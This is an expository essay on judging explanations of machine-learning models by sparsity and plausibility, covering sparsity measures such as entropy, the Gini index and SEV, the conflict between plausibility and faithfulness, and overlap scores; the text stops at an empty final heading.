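# Judging explanations of AI models by how sparse they are and how reasonable they look

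## The two criteria and where they come from

Many machine-learning models use calculations too large for a person to follow. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, also known as explainable AI, produce explanations of these models' outputs. An explanation is anything meant to show a person why a model gave an output, such as a list of weighted features, a rule, a heat map over an image, a label or a text. A feature is one of the units that make up an explanation, such as an input variable, a word or a pixel.

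Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, so researchers need a way to judge them. They can test explanations directly by giving them to the doctors or engineers who need them and seeing whether their work improves, but this takes time and money. Function-based evaluation is cheaper. The researcher checks a property of the explanation itself and uses it as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the quality that matters. One such property is sparsity, which means how few features an explanation uses, or how strongly its weight is concentrated on a few. Another is reasonableness, which means how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Research papers usually call it plausibility.

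### One prediction, two explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 people from universities and industry to compare explanations of a neural network. The network used data from COMPAS, an American tool for assessing criminal defendants, to rate each defendant's risk of reoffending as low or high. Its seven input features were age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, length of stay in jail, the degree of the charge, and whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

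In one prompt, the participants saw one defendant and two bar charts. Each chart showed an attribution, which gives every input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. The first came from LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained and reports the weights. The second came from KernelSHAP, which divides the predicted probability among the features so that their shares add up to it. The two charts showed different numbers for the same network, defendant and rating.

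Someone choosing between the charts can ask of each, "How sparse are the features?" and "Does it look reasonable?" Participants raised similar questions without prompting. One, comparing such a pair, wrote that it "seems unlikely that all features contributed", which is a complaint about sparsity based on intuition. Another thought that prior crimes and length of stay should matter. Of the reasons people gave, 32% were that an explanation matched their intuition better, and a similar share, 33%, concerned a method's theory or publication date.

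None of this shows which chart describes the network correctly. One participant saw a possible sign of bias in the data when a third method assigned importance only to age and race, but someone else could have blamed the method.

### The tutorial scale and the taxonomy

Both questions come word for word from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), a tutorial at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its central complaint was that researchers were judging explanations on the principle "You know it when you see it". Been Kim, then at Google Brain, admitted on a slide to having done the same. Kim wanted evidence for comparing one piece of work with another, and set out a scale of evaluation with a quantitative and a qualitative question at each point.

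| | Function-based | Cognition-based | Application-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative question | How sparse are the features? | What factor should change to change the outcome? | How much did we improve patient outcomes? |
| Qualitative question | Does it look reasonable? | What are the discriminative features? | Do scientists find the explanations useful? |
| Cost | Low | Between the two | High |
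| Validity | Low | Between the two | High |

Validity here is the degree to which a measurement captures what the researcher cares about. A measurement can be perfectly precise and still have low validity. Anyone who counts the features in an explanation will get the same number, but that number may have little to do with whether the explanation helps. Kim and Doshi-Velez ask whether an explanation with 5-unit sparsity will save more patients than one with 10-unit sparsity. The only way to find out is to run the kind of study that the count was supposed to make unnecessary. Kim and Doshi-Velez also concede in their slides that the results of application-based evaluation are hard to compare across settings, such as a hospital and a biology laboratory, whereas feature counts are easy to compare.

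The tutorial drew on a paper from the same year, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which divides evaluation by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation has people, often lay people, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation on a formal proxy. These categories correspond to the application-based, cognition-based and function-based parts of the tutorial's scale.

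Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper includes a condition that the slides leave out. They write that a functionally grounded test is most appropriate once somebody has validated the proxy, for instance in a human-grounded experiment. A researcher who reports that a new method gives sparser explanations than its rivals therefore assumes that someone has shown, by testing people, that this kind of sparsity is worth having. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives the example of decision trees. If users are known to understand them, tree depth can serve as a proxy, with shorter trees scoring better. Doshi-Velez and Kim make exceptions for methods that are still immature and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical, when a researcher may use an unvalidated proxy.

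Validating sparsity in features also does not automatically validate sparsity in prototypes, which are whole examples that stand for a class. A prototype can carry far more information than a feature, and Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes.

### Simulatability and cognitive chunks

To show that a proxy works, researchers have to test what people can do with an explanation, and they usually test prediction. In the test that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is true. Simulatability is how well people do this. Lipton (2016) used the word in an older, stricter sense in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, applying it to models that a person can step through from start to finish in reasonable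 time. Lipton judged that most people could do that with a linear model of 20 parameters, and that few would suggest it was possible with a thousand. This is the best intuitive argument for sparsity, since a sparse model needs only a short calculation, which a person can carry out.

Kim began the tutorial with a live demonstration in which the audience followed increasingly large decision trees and clapped, stomped or raised a hand depending on where the input led. After the largest tree, Kim asked whether anyone could explain the overall logic of the system. People can follow a single path through a large tree without understanding the tree as a whole.

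Counting features is complicated by cognitive chunks, which are groups of details that a person handles as one unit. Kim's slide set the strings "LMCI, AIU, PSNI" beside "ICML, UAI, NIPS". Both contain the same eleven letters, but a machine-learning researcher reads the second as the names of three conferences and has only three things to remember. Someone outside the field has to remember eleven letters in either case. Similarly, "neurological disorder" may be one chunk to a physician and a long list of diseases to a programmer. An explanation with a given number of features can therefore be harder for one reader than for another. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that introducing new chunks slowed people down more than making the explanation longer did.

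Sparsity and apparent reasonableness can conflict when the reader is an expert. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. The sparser explanation would then look less reasonable to them.

### A glance and a study

The tutorial is not quite consistent with the paper. The paper defines functionally grounded evaluation as needing no human experiments. Under human-grounded evaluation, it lists binary forced choice, a test in which people see pairs of explanations and pick the better one, and calls it a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". Yet the tutorial puts "Does it look reasonable?" at the function-based end of the scale, even though a person has to judge whether an explanation looks reasonable.

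The tutorial's question probably refers to a researcher's own glance at the explanations. The researcher produces some heat maps, sees that they highlight the dog and not the grass, and prints them in the paper without running an experiment. But the researcher chose the examples, knew which method produced them and wanted it to succeed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on automated evaluation, that inspection by developers is open to confirmation bias and that a handful of favourable pictures gives no basis for comparing methods.

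In a well-designed study of reasonableness, the researcher chooses examples by a rule fixed in advance, recruits judges with no stake in the result, hides which method produced each explanation, and counts the answers, so the new method can lose. This takes more work than glancing at the explanations and far less than a clinical trial, so it belongs in the middle of the scale, where the paper puts it.

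Reasonableness can also be functionally grounded in the paper's strict sense if people mark in advance which words or pixels they regard as evidence. A program can then score any number of explanations against those marks without asking anyone again. Dembinsky and colleagues take this view, and their seven desirable properties include Parsimony and Plausibility, which are close to the tutorial's two questions.

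A better-designed study measures more reliably how reasonable an explanation looks, but an explanation that looks reasonable can still be inaccurate. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with heat maps. An odd-looking map may be a correct account of a bad model or an incorrect account of a good one. A sensible-looking map may mean that the model and the explanation method both work, or that both have failed, because the model relied on something else and the method didn't show it. Of these four cases, a viewer who trusts appearances reaches the right conclusion only in the one where both work.

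### Reasonableness and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computed, and an explanation's appearance does not reveal it. The central demand of Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is that faithfulness be kept separate from plausibility. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human judgements of an explanation's quality measure its plausibility, however many people take part.

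It is easy to build a system whose explanations look reasonable but are not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system in which one component makes the decision and a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, supplies the reasons. The generator's text will sound like what people say, but nothing makes it reflect the calculation that led to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that such an explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a reoffending score and believes the stated reasons are the model's own.

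In the reverse case, an accurate explanation looks unreasonable. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. LIME's explanation of one husky mistaken for a wolf highlighted the snow. Snow is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf, but the classifier was using it, and the explanation was valuable because it looked wrong. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

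Kim's tutorial opened with a similar case, a model that had learned to assign asthma patients a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern arose because doctors treated those patients aggressively. The rule uses a single feature, so it is as sparse as possible. A physician would say it looks unreasonable, but anyone who rejected the explanation for that reason would have missed the flaw it revealed in the model.

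An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing of how the model worked. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that users may not need faithfulness when they only want to know whether to rely on a particular output. Faithfulness matters when they want to debug the model, audit it or contest its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

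In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user. Herman lists reducing complexity among the most common ways to make an explanation persuasive. For example, someone might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep, then cut everything below the tenth level so that people can read it. Such trimming can be what makes an explanation look reasonable, so sparsity and reasonableness may not be independent tests. Sparse explanations lose little faithfulness when the model is also sparse. When Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain classifiers that relied on at most ten features per input, its short lists recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered.

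### The case for cheap criteria

Kim and Doshi-Velez grant that proxies such as sparsity are easy to formalise, optimise and evaluate. LIME builds sparsity into its method by looking for the weighted sum that best fits the model near a given input while using no more than a set number of features. A panel of physicians could not be consulted at every step of such a search. A score that is quick to compute also lets a researcher compare dozens of methods on thousands of inputs, repeat the comparison after every change, and publish results that others can check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends automated evaluation because the growing number of techniques requires rapid, scalable comparison. Recruiting specialists to evaluate a method that barely works yet would also waste their time.

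These are good reasons to begin with criteria that are easy to apply, but much of the field uses no others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that most evaluations of attribution methods have been functionally grounded and that application-grounded ones remain rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims in 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in only 11%. A paper without a user study may still meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition by relying on an earlier one, but only if that study tested the same proxy for a similar purpose.

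Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat the value of sparsity as a hypothesis about a given task and test it on the people who perform that task. An explanation with five features might help a doctor at the bedside more than one with ten, but it might leave out what a scientist with more time was looking for.

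## How sparsity is measured and what the number leaves out

An attribution for one output is a list of d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, one for each input feature. For example, the COMPAS network in the study by Krishna and colleagues has seven input features, so each attribution has seven numbers. A sparsity measure turns this list into a single score. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) examines fifteen measures commonly used in fields such as signal and image processing. Different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

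### Counting features

The simplest measure is the number of features with a non-zero score:

count(φ) = the number of features i with φᵢ ≠ 0

Counting the features with nonzero scores works for explanations that either include a feature or leave it out, such as a rule or a LIME list capped at five features. It works badly for attributions that give almost every feature some small score, because a score of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.9. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard consider the count completely inappropriate for noisy data.

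The usual fix is to count only scores that reach a threshold. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which deals with attributions for text, reports the share of words or word pieces whose score is at least 0.1 in absolute value, and a lower share is better. But if twenty words split the credit equally, each scores 0.05 and none reaches the threshold. The share is then zero, which looks like the best possible result even though the credit is spread as evenly as possible. The paper therefore treats low values as good but zero as bad, and also reports a second measure, the Gini index.

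### Measuring concentration

Other measures use the size of the scores. Most begin by turning them into shares of the total:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φ_d|)

Taking absolute values means that a feature counting against the output matters as much as one counting for it. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the complexity of an explanation as the entropy of these shares:

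H(φ) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d)

Entropy measures how evenly an explanation's total weight is spread across features. It is 0 when one feature has all the weight and ln d when all d features have the same weight, so lower values mean a sparser explanation. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted features that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret.

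Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) use the same formula in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, whose inputs are linked items such as papers that cite one another. They chose it because it applies both to methods that score every item and to methods that only select some. When a method selects m items and weights them equally, the entropy is ln m, so ranking explanations by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by the number of items selected.

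The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the shares from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍d₎. Then, summing over k from 1 to d,

G(φ) = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (d − k + ½) / d

Higher values mean a sparser explanation. The index is 0 when all features have equal weight, and its maximum for d features is 1 − 1/d. Papers often give the maximum as 1, as *H-Sets* (2026) does in evaluating explanations of image classifiers. The difference is negligible for an image with thousands of pixels, but an explanation of the COMPAS network cannot score above 0.86.

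Hurley and Rickard argue for the Gini index using six criteria, most of them borrowed from the study of wealth. Moving weight from a large score to a smaller one should lower sparsity, and so should adding the same constant to every score. Multiplying every score by a constant should not change sparsity, and neither should duplicating the whole list. Sparsity should rise when one score grows far beyond the rest, and when features with a score of zero are added. Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index meets all six criteria.

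A fourth measure, mass around zero, comes from computer security. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, point out that an analyst can take in a whole image but cannot investigate a large set of program features at once. Their measure scales the absolute scores to lie between 0 and 1 and gives, for each value r in that range, the share of features that score r or less. In a sparse explanation most scores are near zero, so the curve of these shares rises steeply at the start and then stays flat. Researchers usually report the area under the curve, which equals one minus the average scaled score and is larger for sparser explanations.

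Scaling the scores can make an explanation look sparser than it is. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) uses a curve of this kind with min-max scaling, which maps the smallest score to 0 and the largest to 1. Suppose five features have scores of 0.24, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19. The weight is spread almost evenly, but min-max scaling turns the scores into 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The area under the curve is then 0.80, the same as for an explanation that gives all the weight to one feature. The distortion disappears when some feature already has a score of zero, which is common with long inputs.

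### Two explanations ranked in opposite orders

Consider two attributions over the same five features:

A = (0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025)

B = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0)

| Measure | Sparser when | A | B | Sparser explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of non-zero features | lower | 5 | 2 | B |
| Entropy, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) | lower | 0.46 | 0.69 | A |
| Gini index | higher | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
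| Mass around zero, area (scores divided by the largest) | higher | 0.78 | 0.60 | A |

For the Gini index, the multipliers (d − k + ½)/d are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the largest share gets the smallest multiplier. For A, the sum is 0.025 × 2.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the index is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. For B, the sum is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, so the index is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. A has the same entropy as about 1.6 equally weighted features, and B has the same entropy as exactly 2.

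Both rankings are valid. Someone who has to check every feature has five to check in A and two in B, while someone who only wants the main reason gets most of it from a single feature in A. A threshold of 0.1 would reverse the ranking in the first row of the table, leaving one feature in A and two in B. A claim that one method gives sparser explanations than another therefore means little without the name of the measure.

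The formulas can't show which measure is best for a reader. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) survey the field's mathematical definitions in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands. They observe that the formulas all measure some notion of size, and that entropy may not match how people think of complexity.

### Sparse models and sparse decisions

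Sparsity can also be a property of a whole model. It might be measured by the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model or the number of leaves in a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people need to understand the whole model when they are doing science or looking for bias, and a single decision when they want it justified, such as the rejection of a loan application.

A model that uses many features can still make decisions that depend on very few. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, measure this with the Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV. They compare the person whose classification needs explaining with a reference, such as a typical member of the population, whom the model puts in the opposite class. For any set S of features, let x_S be a hypothetical person with the applicant's values for the features in S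 and the reference's values for all the others. There are two versions of the measure:

SEV⁺ = the size of the smallest S for which the model classifies x_S as it classifies the applicant

SEV⁻ = the smallest number of features to leave out of S for the model to classify x_S as it classifies the reference

In the paper's example, the model gives a high-risk credit rating to an applicant who rents a home, has a high-school education and wants to borrow more than $10,000. It gives a low-risk rating to the reference person, who has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a loan of $5,000 to $10,000. Giving the reference person the larger loan is enough to change their rating to high-risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Giving the applicant the smaller loan changes their rating to low-risk only if either housing or education changes too, so SEV⁻ is 2. A bank could truthfully tell the applicant that the size of the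 loan would make an otherwise typical borrower high-risk, but the applicant would still be high-risk after asking for the smaller loan.

Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of sparsity on census data used to predict income. A logistic regression trained to be sparse had zero coefficients for 88% of its terms and an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. An ordinary one with almost no zero coefficients averaged 2.30. Training models to lower SEV⁺ brought the average down to 1.00, although these models had no zero coefficients at all. Without special training, neural networks and boosted trees that used up to 20 features of German credit applications had average SEV⁻ values of 1.58, but boosted trees averaged about 4 on a set of home-equity credit applications.

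The features with the largest attributions do not always decide the outcome. For a COMPAS model with seven features, Sun and colleagues ranked the features by their LIME or SHAP scores and switched them to the reference values in that order. On average, they had to switch about half of the features before the decision changed, more than the minimum that SEV⁻ finds.

SEV depends on the choice of reference, and it can involve combinations of features that no real person could have, because in life a change in one feature often changes others. It also doesn't show how many alternative explanations there are. For one COMPAS defendant, either fewer prior crimes or fewer juvenile misdemeanours would have changed the model's prediction, but SEV⁻ is 1 whether one feature or several could change it on their own.

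A third version excludes features that a person can't change. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and sex from explanations of a COMPAS model, 34% of the decisions had no explanation left. Training the model for the restricted measure reduced this to 3%, while accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65. They warn that such restrictions may obscure a model's biases, since an explanation that leaves out age can't show that the model relies on it.

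### Scoring an explanation without consulting the model

SEV requires running the model, but the count, entropy, Gini index and mass around zero use only the attribution. A method that named age as the sole reason for every COMPAS rating, without using the network at all, would produce explanations with a count of 1, an entropy of 0 and the highest Gini index possible with seven features. These explanations would be as sparse as possible but contain no information about the network. Warnecke and colleagues note that a method that assigns high relevance to a few meaningless features is sparse but not accurate.

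Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, can gain sparsity by giving a score of zero to pixels the network relies on. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, often an all-black image. Each pixel's score is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that pixel along the path from x′ to x. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel in the image, so these pixels score zero even if the network relies on them being black.

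*GANMEX* (2020) is about explaining why a network chose one class over another specific class. Similar classes differ in only a few places, so a sparser map should be more likely to be correct. However, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline reached a Gini index comparable to those of the best methods, and the paper suggests that it did so partly by wrongly hiding key features.

An explanation can also be sparse simply because of the input. Most of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is black. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that on such data even an ordinary network's attributions have a good Gini index. The paper therefore measures how much a new training method improves the index on the same input, which is more informative than the raw value.

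### Changing the units

A sparsity score also depends on how the analyst divides the input into features. Suppose the four small features in explanation A are four ways of recording juvenile offences, and an analyst reports them as one feature with their combined weight. The explanation becomes (0.9, 0.1), although the model and the total credit given to juvenile offences are unchanged. The count drops from 5 to 2 and the entropy from 0.46 to 0.33, so the explanation is sparser by both measures. The Gini index drops from 0.70 to 0.40, so by that measure the explanation is less sparse.

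Splitting features into several inputs can also raise an explanation's Gini index. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* uses a dataset that describes mushrooms by 22 properties. Before training, software converts these into 120 yes-or-no inputs, one for each possible value of each property. If an explanation gives all 22 properties of a mushroom equal weight, its Gini index over the properties is 0, the least sparse score possible. Over the 120 inputs, 22 share the weight and 98 have none, so the index is 1 − 22/120, or 0.82. The count of nonzero weights and the entropy stay the same. The Gini index rises because it meets Hurley and Rickard's criterion that adding zeros should increase sparsity. That criterion is reasonable for signals, but it makes the index a poor way to compare explanations of models with different numbers of inputs.

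Regrouping can change the attributions as well as the score. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes an experiment that kept one racial category separate, merged all the others and trained a classifier on the merged data. In every version, the average SHAP value for race fell, and so did the share of people for whom race was the most important feature. That share fell drastically when only the white category was kept separate. Importance moved to other features. Since the researchers trained a new classifier each time, some of the shift may reflect a real change in the model. Still, a company that wanted an auditor to overlook race could look for a grouping that made it less prominent.

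The choice of unit also prevents a fair comparison between features and prototypes. An explanation of a COMPAS rating might consist of one similar past defendant or five weighted features, a count of 1 against 5. But the past defendant comes with seven attributes, and the reader has to work out which of them matter, so the count could equally be 7 against 5. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the form of the units and the number of units as separate properties of an explanation. The same problem affects features inside language models, where researchers choose the total number of features in advance.

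### Why faithfulness pulls the other way

Rathee and colleagues point out that the complete input is a faithful explanation, because it determines what the model does. But it is useless to a reader. Their fidelity test keeps the parts of the input that the explanation selects, replaces the rest with random values drawn from the data, and records how often the model's prediction stays the same. If the explanation selects the whole input, the prediction always stays the same. Allowing an explanation more features can never lower the best fidelity it could achieve and can only make the explanation less sparse.

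The conflict is mild when the model relies on few features, as in the LIME test by Ribeiro and colleagues. It is also mild when the model uses many features but one or two determine the particular decision, as in many of Sun and colleagues' experiments.

*BAGEL* reports results in which sparser explanations are sometimes more faithful and sometimes less. On a citation network of scientific papers, with one type of graph neural network, the Zorro method had an entropy of 1.48 and a fidelity of 0.97. Five other methods gave a weight to every paper in the neighbourhood. Of these, GNNExplainer was the least sparse, with an entropy of 2.51, but the most faithful, with a fidelity of 0.65. A simple gradient method was sparser, at 2.35, but its fidelity of 0.17 was barely above the 0.16 that an empty explanation achieves. The comparison is loose, because the entropy covers only the choice of papers,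 while the fidelity test also involves each paper's features.

Averaging explanations to improve them leads to the same conflict. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two attributions, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an entropy of 0. Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two features. One of their remedies moves step by step from each original explanation towards the average, and from the average towards the originals, taking a step only if it lowers the entropy. The result is never more complex than any of the originals. The remedy has no equivalent guarantee of faithfulness, which they call hard to codify and "even harder to aggregate".

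### Scores that count both

Researchers who use sparsity measures can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that they never meant sparsity to be used alone. Warnecke and colleagues require an explanation to be both accurate and sparse. Bhatt and colleagues list high faithfulness next to low complexity, and *H-Sets* reports a faithfulness score with the Gini index. The method that always names age would fail a test of faithfulness. Researchers must still decide between two methods when one is sparser and the other more faithful.

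In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) tested 20 methods that score how relevant each character in a domain name is to a classifier that detects malicious domains. Some malware finds its operator's server by generating thousands of domain names and trying each in turn, and the classifiers are meant to recognise such names from their characters. Drichel and Meyer measured sparsity by mass around zero. To measure what they call fidelity, they removed between one and ten of the highest-scoring characters and recorded the classifier's accuracy. Lower accuracy is better here, because a classifier should do badly without the characters it relies on.

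Drichel and Meyer found that the sparsest method was a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. It scored 0.791 for sparsity, while integrated gradients came fifth with 0.751. When they multiplied sparsity by one minus fidelity, integrated gradients came first with 0.655 and the sparsest method came third with 0.634. When they replaced characters with a padding symbol instead of deleting them, the scores were 0.557 and 0.481 respectively, and the sparsest method came tenth. Both versions of the test are imperfect, because deleting characters changes the name's length, which is itself a clue for the classifier, and padding creates inputs unlike any in the training data. Drichel and Meyer concluded that high sparsity is useful only if a method identifies the relevant features correctly, but they kept the sparsest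 method among the five they used in the rest of the study.

Multiplying a sparsity score by a second score is easy but hard to justify. If the sparsity score halves and the second score doubles, the product stays the same, but an analyst has no particular reason to accept that trade-off.

Other combined scores fix either sparsity or faithfulness and measure the other. For explanations that score parts of a graph, Rathee and colleagues keep the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. At each size, they measure how far the predicted probability falls when the model receives only the selected part, and how far it falls when the model receives everything else. If the explanation is faithful, the probability falls little with the selected part and a lot without it. Every method selects the same number of items, so none can score well by including everything.

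Effective complexity, which Subhash and colleagues take from Nguyen and Martínez, works in the opposite direction. It fixes the error that a user will tolerate, ε, and finds the smallest k for which

expected loss between f(x) and f(x with only the top k features kept) < ε

The expectation is over random values for the features that are not kept. An explanation gains nothing by ranking an irrelevant feature first, because it still needs enough other features to bring the model's output close enough to the original. SEV works similarly, but it requires the model's decision to change or be restored, and it takes the missing values from a reference person.

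These scores address the problem of explanations that ignore the model, but not the choice of units, since merging two features can still reduce k by one. They also can't show what a highlighted feature stands for. In Drichel and Meyer's study, the explanations often marked the dots in a domain name as important. They suspected that the classifier was using the dots to infer the length of the name and the number of its parts. To check, they generated names of every possible length in the style of one piece of malware. The share that the classifier called harmless rose rapidly at 69, 133 and 197 characters, the lengths at which a valid name needs another dot. An explanation that highlights one dot is very sparse and may score well when a researcher deletes the dot and measures the change in output, but finding out what the dot meant took a further experiment.

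The right tolerance also depends on the user. In Subhash and colleagues' examples, a patient who wants to know what to change to reduce their risk of heart disease needs a list with no false entries. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can weed out false entries, but it is worse for them if the explanation omits something real.

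## How reasonableness is measured and how often papers rely on it

Researchers judge reasonableness in four main ways. They may look at some explanations themselves, ask people to rate them, ask people to choose between two, or have people mark the relevant evidence in advance and measure how much the explanation overlaps with it. None of these methods requires knowing what the model computed.

### Looking, rating and choosing

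In the least rigorous method, an author picks a few examples and judges whether they look reasonable. Surveys of the field call this anecdotal evidence. Readers can't tell how many explanations the author looked at. If a method produces a sensible heat map for one image in ten, an author who looks at 60 images will find about six to print. The printed examples could look the same for a method that succeeds nine times in ten. Printing a random sample would fix this with almost no extra work.

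Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, list studies that asked participants to score explanations for reasonableness, satisfaction, usefulness, fluency or trust. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations raise satisfaction compared with no explanation, whether or not they are correct. A study that compares a new method only with no explanation is therefore likely to favour the method. Dembinsky and colleagues report that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with people's cultural background. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review which found that satisfaction is more informative when it comes from experts, because lay people's satisfaction may not reflect an explanation's quality. A separate experiment is needed to find out whether highly rated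 explanations also improve people's performance.

A forced choice between two explanations avoids the need to interpret a score such as four out of five, but the researcher has to supply a fair alternative. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found studies in which the alternative was clearly worse, with grammatical errors or flawed logic. Even when the alternative is fair, people may only be choosing the better of two bad explanations.

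In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues object to asking participants which explanation is "better" without telling them what the explanation is for. Their criteria include both coherence (consistency with what the user already knows) and novelty (information that surprises the user). A scientist hoping for a discovery may value novelty more, while a participant with no goal can judge by little except familiarity.

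Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, conclude that forced choice roughly measures plausibility, not understanding or faithfulness. They also argue that people can't understand an explanation unless it is plausible. That seems too strong, because when LIME highlighted snow as the reason a classifier had called a husky a wolf, participants understood the explanation well enough to stop trusting the classifier.

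### Overlap with what people marked

Once people have marked the relevant pixels or words, a program can score an explanation by its overlap with their marks. Let H be the set of pixels that people marked and M the set that the map highlights. The most common score, intersection over union, is

IoU = (number of pixels in both H and M) / (number of pixels in H or M or both)

Suppose people mark 40 pixels, the map highlights 40, and 30 pixels are in both sets. Together the two sets cover 50 pixels, so the IoU is 30/50 = 0.6.

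The F1 score combines precision, the share of highlighted pixels that people marked, with recall, the share of marked pixels that the map highlights:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, precision and recall are both 30/40, so F1 is 0.75. For text, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the score is called token F1. For a single input, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank explanations of that input the same way. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate-speech detection, lists 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) as "IoU-F1" next to token F1, although the two are equal on any single text.

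Most heat maps give every pixel a score, so a researcher must choose a cut-off before computing either measure. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which needs no cut-off because it uses only the map's highest-scoring point. If that point falls on an object of the named category, it counts as a hit. The final score is the share of hits, averaged over categories.

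The table compares three maps of an image in which people marked 40 pixels.

| Map | IoU | F1 | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels, 30 of them marked, highest point outside the marks | 0.60 | 0.75 | Miss |
| 10 pixels, all of them marked | 0.25 | 0.40 | Hit |
| 40 pixels, all in the background | 0 | 0 | Miss |

The second map does badly on IoU and F1 because it is the sparsest. Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal between two versions of their own method. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which tends to leave only the most distinctive part of the animal. The contrastive version scored 72.3% in the pointing game on a difficult set of photographs, against 60.4% for the plain version. But it did worse at drawing a box around an image's main object, where it was wrong 57.0% of the time, against 38.7% for the plain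 version.

Overlap scores also need a baseline. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on VOC07, a standard collection of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to one of the networks, scored 68.1%, which is worse than this baseline that ignores the image. On COCO, a collection with more crowded scenes, pointing at the centre scored 27.7% and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 32.5%. Zhang and colleagues also counted points up to 15 pixels outside an object as hits, to be fair to a method with very coarse maps. With that margin, a map that highlights an object's immediate surroundings can also score a hit.

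### When a correct explanation scores zero

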